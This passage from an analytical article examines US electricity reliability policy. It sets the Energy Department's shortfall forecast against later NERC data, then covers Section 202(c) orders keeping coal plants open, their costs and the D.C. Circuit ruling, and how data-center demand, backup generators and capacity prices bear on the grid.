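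Ricks thought the department had designed the study to justify emergency orders, but he conceded that there are real risks. St. John describes some of them: backlogs in connecting new plants, harsher heat waves and cold snaps, and a July 2025 law that makes solar, wind and batteries more expensive to build.

### What later data show

The department promises on its web page *Reliability* to update the method regularly, but by June 2026 it had posted no new edition there. The page also gives different supply figures, 154 GW of planned capacity, of which 19 GW can run around the clock, without explaining the difference.

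NERC's January 2026 assessment is the best later check on the department's figures, because it uses the same threshold of 2.4 shortfall hours a year. For 2029 it puts PJM at about 10 hours, MISO at 6.6, Texas at 3.6 and SPP at none. For 2030, with closures, the department puts PJM at 430 hours, MISO at 38, Texas at 45 and SPP at 380. PJM's reserve margin drops from 18.9% to 13.9% from 2029 to 2030, so some of its gap reflects a real change, but it is hard to explain a fortyfold difference by one year. NERC's regional studies also weigh many possible outcomes, and their methods vary.

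NERC still finds the overall outlook worsening, with five US areas exceeding the threshold in 2029. The worst is the Basin area around Utah and southern Idaho, with 310 hours of shortfall and unserved energy equal to about 20 hours of full outage. That is worse than PJM in the department's headline case, and the department saw little danger in that part of the country. The Pacific Northwest has 85 hours of shortfall, but its unserved energy equals only about 19 minutes of full outage, so the number of hours alone is again a poor measure of severity.

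Like the department, NERC left out most of the fast-track projects. It says MISO's fast-track projects would eliminate that region's reserve shortfall if they are built on time. PJM's program attracted 11 GW of proposals, though many projects there still face the delays that Haque described. Reviewing the assessment, Grid Strategies argued that NERC was too pessimistic and that every region could meet its summer peak in 2030. That conclusion depends on four corrections, including lower demand from data centers. It also leaves open whether every region could meet demand in winter, when most of the department's remaining shortfalls occur.

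Plant owners have also begun to change their plans. NERC now counts 105 GW of confirmed and announced closures over ten years, about 10 GW fewer than a year earlier. The department had assumed that nearly the same amount would close by 2030. But NERC's count of fossil capacity fell by 21 GW between 2024 and 2025, faster than the 17 GW a year that the department's total implies. Part of that drop came from MISO lowering the ratings of plants that were still running.

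Some regions have added capacity quickly. Between June 2025 and May 2026, Texas added about 16 GW, MISO 10 GW and SPP 4 GW, most of it renewable, according to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee document critical of the administration's renewables policy. In that one year, MISO added almost half of what the department had assumed it would add by 2030. These are nameplate figures, not reduced for winter availability.

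According to Energy Central, NERC found that every region could meet its expected peak demand in the summer of 2026, and that new solar, storage and gas had outpaced demand growth in many regions. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) cites analysts who called this a reprieve before data-center demand catches up.

The evidence from winter storms is mixed. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reported that unplanned outages fell sharply and that grid operators avoided planned blackouts through better preparation and transfers between regions. But Patel (2026), in *Five Winters After Uri*, wrote that the grid ran "very close to the edge" during Storm Fern. Coal and gas plants were also less dependable over 2025 as a whole. NERC found that outages made 39.8 TWh more coal generation and 19.1 TWh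 more gas generation unavailable than in 2024, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*. The combined increase is equivalent to losing almost 7 GW of capacity for a whole year.

*New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner) quotes NERC's president, Jim Robb, as saying in November 2026 that the supply outlook for the coming winter had improved but demand was growing rapidly. NERC named pipelines and transmission lines in the Midwest, the Southeast and New England as weak points (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). New England is the only region that never runs short in the department's model, which does not include fuel failures. New York also passed the department's test for 2030, with no new data centers assigned to it. Its grid operator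 now expects to be 225 megawatts short in 2033 and 1,850 megawatts short by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*).

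## Wright's remedies and what has happened since

Wright has ordered old power plants to stay open, told AI companies to supply their own electricity, and pressed federal regulators to speed up grid connections for data centers. His department has also let grid operators call on private backup generators in emergencies and paid for power line upgrades. The plant orders came first, and a federal appeals court has struck one of them down.

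### Keeping old plants open

Section 202(c) applies during a war, or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity. Earlier secretaries used it for short crises. On May 23, 2025, Wright used it to stop Consumers Energy from closing J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan, on May 31. He issued another order later that month for Eddystone, an oil and gas plant near Philadelphia. The grid operators had not asked for these orders, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026).

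Each order lasts about 90 days, so the department keeps renewing them. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists renewals for plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Indiana, Colorado, Washington and Florida. POWER counted 40 orders and extensions by mid-March 2026, including brief permissions that grid operators requested during storms. At that point the department was keeping about 4.4 GW of capacity open at six plants. The Stanton plant in Orlando became the seventh in June.

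The Department of Energy claims a much larger effect. Its *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) puts the coal capacity "saved from going offline" in 2025 at more than 17 GW. But according to EIA, owners had planned to retire only 8.0 GW of coal capacity that year, and they retired 2.6 GW. The 17 GW figure can be right only if it includes plants due to close in later years.

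The plants have run less than they used to. Utility Dive compared their output under the orders with the same months of the previous four years:

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Operation under the orders, to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | 1,420 | 46% of potential output, down from 66% |
| Schahfer, Indiana | 847 | 17%, down from 24%; one of two units idle since summer 2025 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | 380 per unit | 0.5%, about the same as before |
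| Centralia, Washington | 730 | None |
| Craig 1, Colorado | 446 | Two weeks in April |
| Culley 2, Indiana | 104 | 14%, down from 22% |

By Wright's own rule, a plant that sits idle most of the year is worth keeping if it runs at the peak, so low output alone does not count against the orders. The bigger problem is that some of the plants could not run at all. In June 2026, four of the 11 units under orders were out of operation. Owners who expect to close a plant stop spending on it, and it then needs many repairs at once. CenterPoint asked Wright to let its Culley unit retire because repairs would cost up to $20.5 million and take 14 weeks.

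Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to FERC's chairman, has objected that old plants are prone to fail in extreme weather, when the grid most needs them. The record from Storm Fern is mixed. According to the Department of Energy, the two Schahfer units ran at just over 285 megawatts, about a third of their capacity. Stanton did much better, generating 66,230 megawatt-hours in seven days, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). That is an average of 394 megawatts, or about 85% of its capacity. However, the department did not order Stanton to stay open until four months later, so the unit's performance in the storm shows that it is useful but doesn't show that the order was. Its owner had also bought a gas plant of about the same size to replace it.

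John Moura, NERC's director of reliability assessments, told FERC in February 2026 that the orders had helped overall, especially that winter, though "some are helpful, some maybe not," as Utility Dive reported. Nikhil Kumar of GridLab agreed that extra capacity always helps reliability, but he saw no near-term risk in the regions concerned and said, "There is no emergency." MISO's spring 2026 auction supports Kumar's view for Campbell and the Indiana plants, because it left the region with reserves 3.5 percentage points above its 7.9% target.

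### What the orders cost

Consumers Energy spent $401 million to run Campbell through March 2026 and earned $221 million from selling the power. It is seeking the remaining $180 million from customers across northern and central MISO, including some in Iowa, Minnesota and North Dakota. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the company's cost had passed $300 million by November. That figure must also be net of power sales, because gross spending had already reached $401 million in March. TransAlta is seeking $19.9 million for Centralia, which generated no power.

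Planetizen's *Trump’s emergency orders to resuscitate coal plants cost ratepayers $593 million* (2026) reports that the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups challenging the orders in court, estimated the total cost for six coal plants at $593 million. So Campbell accounts for about half. Net costs may overstate the burden, because additional supply can lower market prices for everyone. But they leave out pollution, and Campbell emitted about 5.7 million short tons of carbon dioxide in its first year or so under the orders.

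Grid Strategies forecast in Earthjustice's *The Cost of Federal Mandates to Retain Fossil-Burning Power Plants* (2025) that the cost would reach $3.1 billion a year by 2028 if the department stopped every large fossil plant from retiring. The Sierra Club, another opponent in court, estimated in June 2026 that the seven plants cost about $549 million a year. Wright told Chow that he would not keep every plant open, so the $3.1 billion figure is an upper limit unless his policy changes.

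Wright defends the orders by arguing that most of the plants are closing for political reasons, because politicians or regulators agreed to shut them well before the end of their useful lives. To add capacity quickly, he argued, the country should first "stop digging the hole." State regulators did approve Campbell's closure, but the company had proposed it, and both the regulators and MISO found that the replacement plants would more than make up for the lost generation, at lower prices. At Culley and Craig, the owners have asked to be released from the orders.

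### The court ruling

Opponents have challenged both the forecast and the plant orders. In August 2025, nine state attorneys general, Maryland's Office of People's Counsel (which represents utility customers) and several clean-energy groups asked the department to reconsider its July report. They treated the report as a formal order because the Federal Power Act requires opponents to request a rehearing before they can sue.

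The first court ruling came in a separate Campbell case that Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations brought in July 2025. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The judges held that Section 202(c) applies only when a lack of electricity threatens substantial harm and the department, rather than the states, must act immediately.

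The court based this reading partly on the order of the law's provisions. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to plan together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets federal regulators order a connection or a sale of power, but only when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c), which allows the Secretary to act alone, comes last, and the judges took it to be a last resort. They added that states have decided for almost a century which plants to build and close. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the department had pointed to "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" without saying how severe or likely the shortfall was, or when and where it would occur.

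The July report appeared after the first Campbell order, so the department could not have relied on it for that order. The report would fill some of the gaps, since it gives the location and size of the projected shortfalls. But it gives no probability for its scenario, and states would have several years to respond to a shortage in 2030. Under the court's test, it is hard to see how a 2030 forecast alone could justify an emergency order.

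The ruling has not closed the plant, because it covered only the first order, which had already expired. Wright issued a seventh on November 13. The department asked for a rehearing on October 26, arguing that the law does not require it to defer to states, and West Virginia and 12 other states filed a supporting brief. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) reports challenges to orders at six plants in five states.

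### Bring your own power

Wright's message to developers is that "you got to bring the energy with you" if the grid has no power available. He said this during New York's Climate Week in September 2025, according to Axios' *Data centers should be ready to bring their own power, Wright says*. He went further with Chow, saying that a company needing a gigawatt must bring more than a gigawatt of new capacity.

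The additional capacity makes sense because power plants break down. PJM credits an efficient gas plant with 78% of its capacity, so a data center would need about 1.28 GW of gas capacity to add a dependable gigawatt.

Neil Chatterjee, who chaired FERC in Trump's first term, warned that putting data centers next to power plants could leave households short of power on very hot or cold days. If a grid operator had to choose, he said, "I guarantee you it's going to the data center." Wright called concerns about reliability legitimate but blamed the Biden administration for not supporting enough growth in power supply.

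Chatterjee's warning is strongest when a data center takes over the output of an existing plant, because the grid then loses supply that other customers were using. A data center that builds a new plant doesn't reduce that supply, though it may still need the grid when its plant fails. His prediction about who would lose power also depends on the rules for emergencies. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut off large new customers in an emergency, which would protect households first. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write rules for data centers beside power plants.

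Developers have partly adopted the idea, though many of the data centers planned with their own power plants have not been built yet. Gas turbines are also scarce, so a company that buys one for itself may delay a utility that wanted it.

### Faster connections and stronger lines

In October 2025 Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting customers larger than 20 megawatts to the high-voltage network. His proposal would make those customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. It would also speed up reviews for data centers that agree to cut their electricity use or bring their own generation. Wright asked for final action by the end of April 2026, and the commission acted in June.

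The proposal moves federal regulators into an area that states have largely controlled, and state regulators objected to it for that reason. The legal dispute resembles the one over Campbell, although the federal case is stronger here because FERC does regulate interstate transmission. Connecting customers faster adds demand without adding supply. Unless the new customers can cut their use when power is short or bring their own power plants, a successful rule would make the shortages Wright forecasts arrive sooner.

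Grid upgrades address a different bottleneck. In September 2026 the department awarded nearly $2 billion for projects that it expects to yield 23 GW. Utilities can, for instance, replace old wires with ones that carry more current, or use sensors to find out when cool weather lets a line carry more. Such upgrades can be much quicker than building a new line, and would suit places such as PJM's southern zone, which needs to import power.

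But the 23 GW can't be equivalent to 23 GW of new plants. The awards come to less than $90 per kilowatt, while a new gas plant costs roughly $2,000 per kilowatt or more. Even if the recipients add several times the federal money, they are mostly buying capacity to carry power that plants elsewhere must still generate. When a whole region is short of power, those plants may have none to spare.

### Backup generators

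Many data centers have diesel generators in case the grid fails, but air-pollution permits limit how often they can run. Wright's department has used Section 202(c) to lift those limits in emergencies, and in these cases the grid operators asked for the orders.

The first order came on January 24, 2026, for Texas, as Storm Fern arrived. Orders for PJM and Duke Energy in the Carolinas followed two days later. The orders let the operators call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency. At that level, an operator is cutting off customers or is about to.

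PJM then obtained the same kind of permission for six periods between May and October 2026. The Department of Energy also granted it to SPP in July and August and to Duke in September. Two of PJM's periods fell in mid-May and mid-October, outside the usual summer peak and at times when plant owners often take units out of service for maintenance. This suggests that PJM's margins are now thin even outside the hottest weeks.

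The orders only allow generators to run, so they are not evidence that any did. Of Wright's remedies, this one probably fits Section 202(c) best, because each order lasts only days and is issued in response to a specific request. It also provides some of the flexibility that Norris and colleagues studied. However, running the generators pollutes the local air, often in places with many data centers close together.

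### Can data centers lower prices?

Wright also argues that data centers can reduce electricity prices by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. This is correct under certain conditions.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines, regardless of how much it sells, and sells 10 TWh. Each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of fixed cost. A new data center then uses 2.5 TWh a year, or about 285 megawatts around the clock. If the existing system can serve it, the same $1 billion is spread over 12.5 TWh, and the fixed cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

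Now suppose the utility has to build a plant and new lines for the data center. If the new equipment adds $250 million a year in costs, the fixed cost returns to 10 cents and nobody gains. If it adds $400 million, the fixed cost rises to 11.2 cents. The utility can protect its other customers by charging the data center the whole $400 million, but their bills fall only if the data center also pays part of the original $1 billion.

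Wright accepts this condition. He told Chow that large technology companies have "got to pay rates that help stop the price rise," and that this had not always happened.

Past data partly support him. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growth in a state's electricity use had tended to hold down its average retail price in the preceding years. But much of that growth came when the grid had spare capacity, as in the first case in the example.

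PJM is now closer to the second case, and its capacity market adds another problem. The auction pays every plant in an area the same price, so when supply is tight, new demand also raises the cost of serving existing customers. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 for the next year, then to $329.17 and $333.44 in the two auctions held in 2025, both of which hit a cap. For a household that contributes 3 kilowatts to peak demand, the annual cost rises from about $32 to $365 if its supplier passes on the full cost.

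PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for the year starting in June 2025 to existing and expected data centers. Plant closures and stricter ratings for existing plants also contributed by reducing supply. The December 2025 auction fell about 6.6 GW short of PJM's reserve target, even at the capped price. That shortfall is good evidence for Wright's view that supply is too small, but also against his view that data centers will soon make power cheaper in PJM's region.

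His plant orders don't clearly help with prices either. Earthjustice put the Campbell plant's net cost at $642,000 a day, or about $450 per megawatt per day. That is more than PJM paid for capacity at its capped price, though Campbell is in a different market.

### Has the grid run short?

No US region appears to have cut off customers because data centers pushed demand above supply. Storm Fern left hundreds of thousands of people in the South without power, but mainly because ice brought down local lines. More power plants would not have helped them. Howland reported that grid operators got through the winter without planned blackouts.

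Operators have cut off customers for other reasons. On May 25, 2025, two days after the first Campbell order, MISO had utilities around New Orleans disconnect about 100,000 customers. Several plants and a major line were out of service, and the remaining lines could not bring in enough power from elsewhere. Data centers did not cause the outage, and the Campbell coal plant in Michigan could have done little to prevent it.

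Wright said in November 2026 that keeping plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives." The absence of blackouts is consistent with both his claim and Kumar's view that there was no emergency. To show that an order prevented a blackout, the department would need to identify an hour when the region's remaining reserves were smaller than the output of the plant it had kept open.
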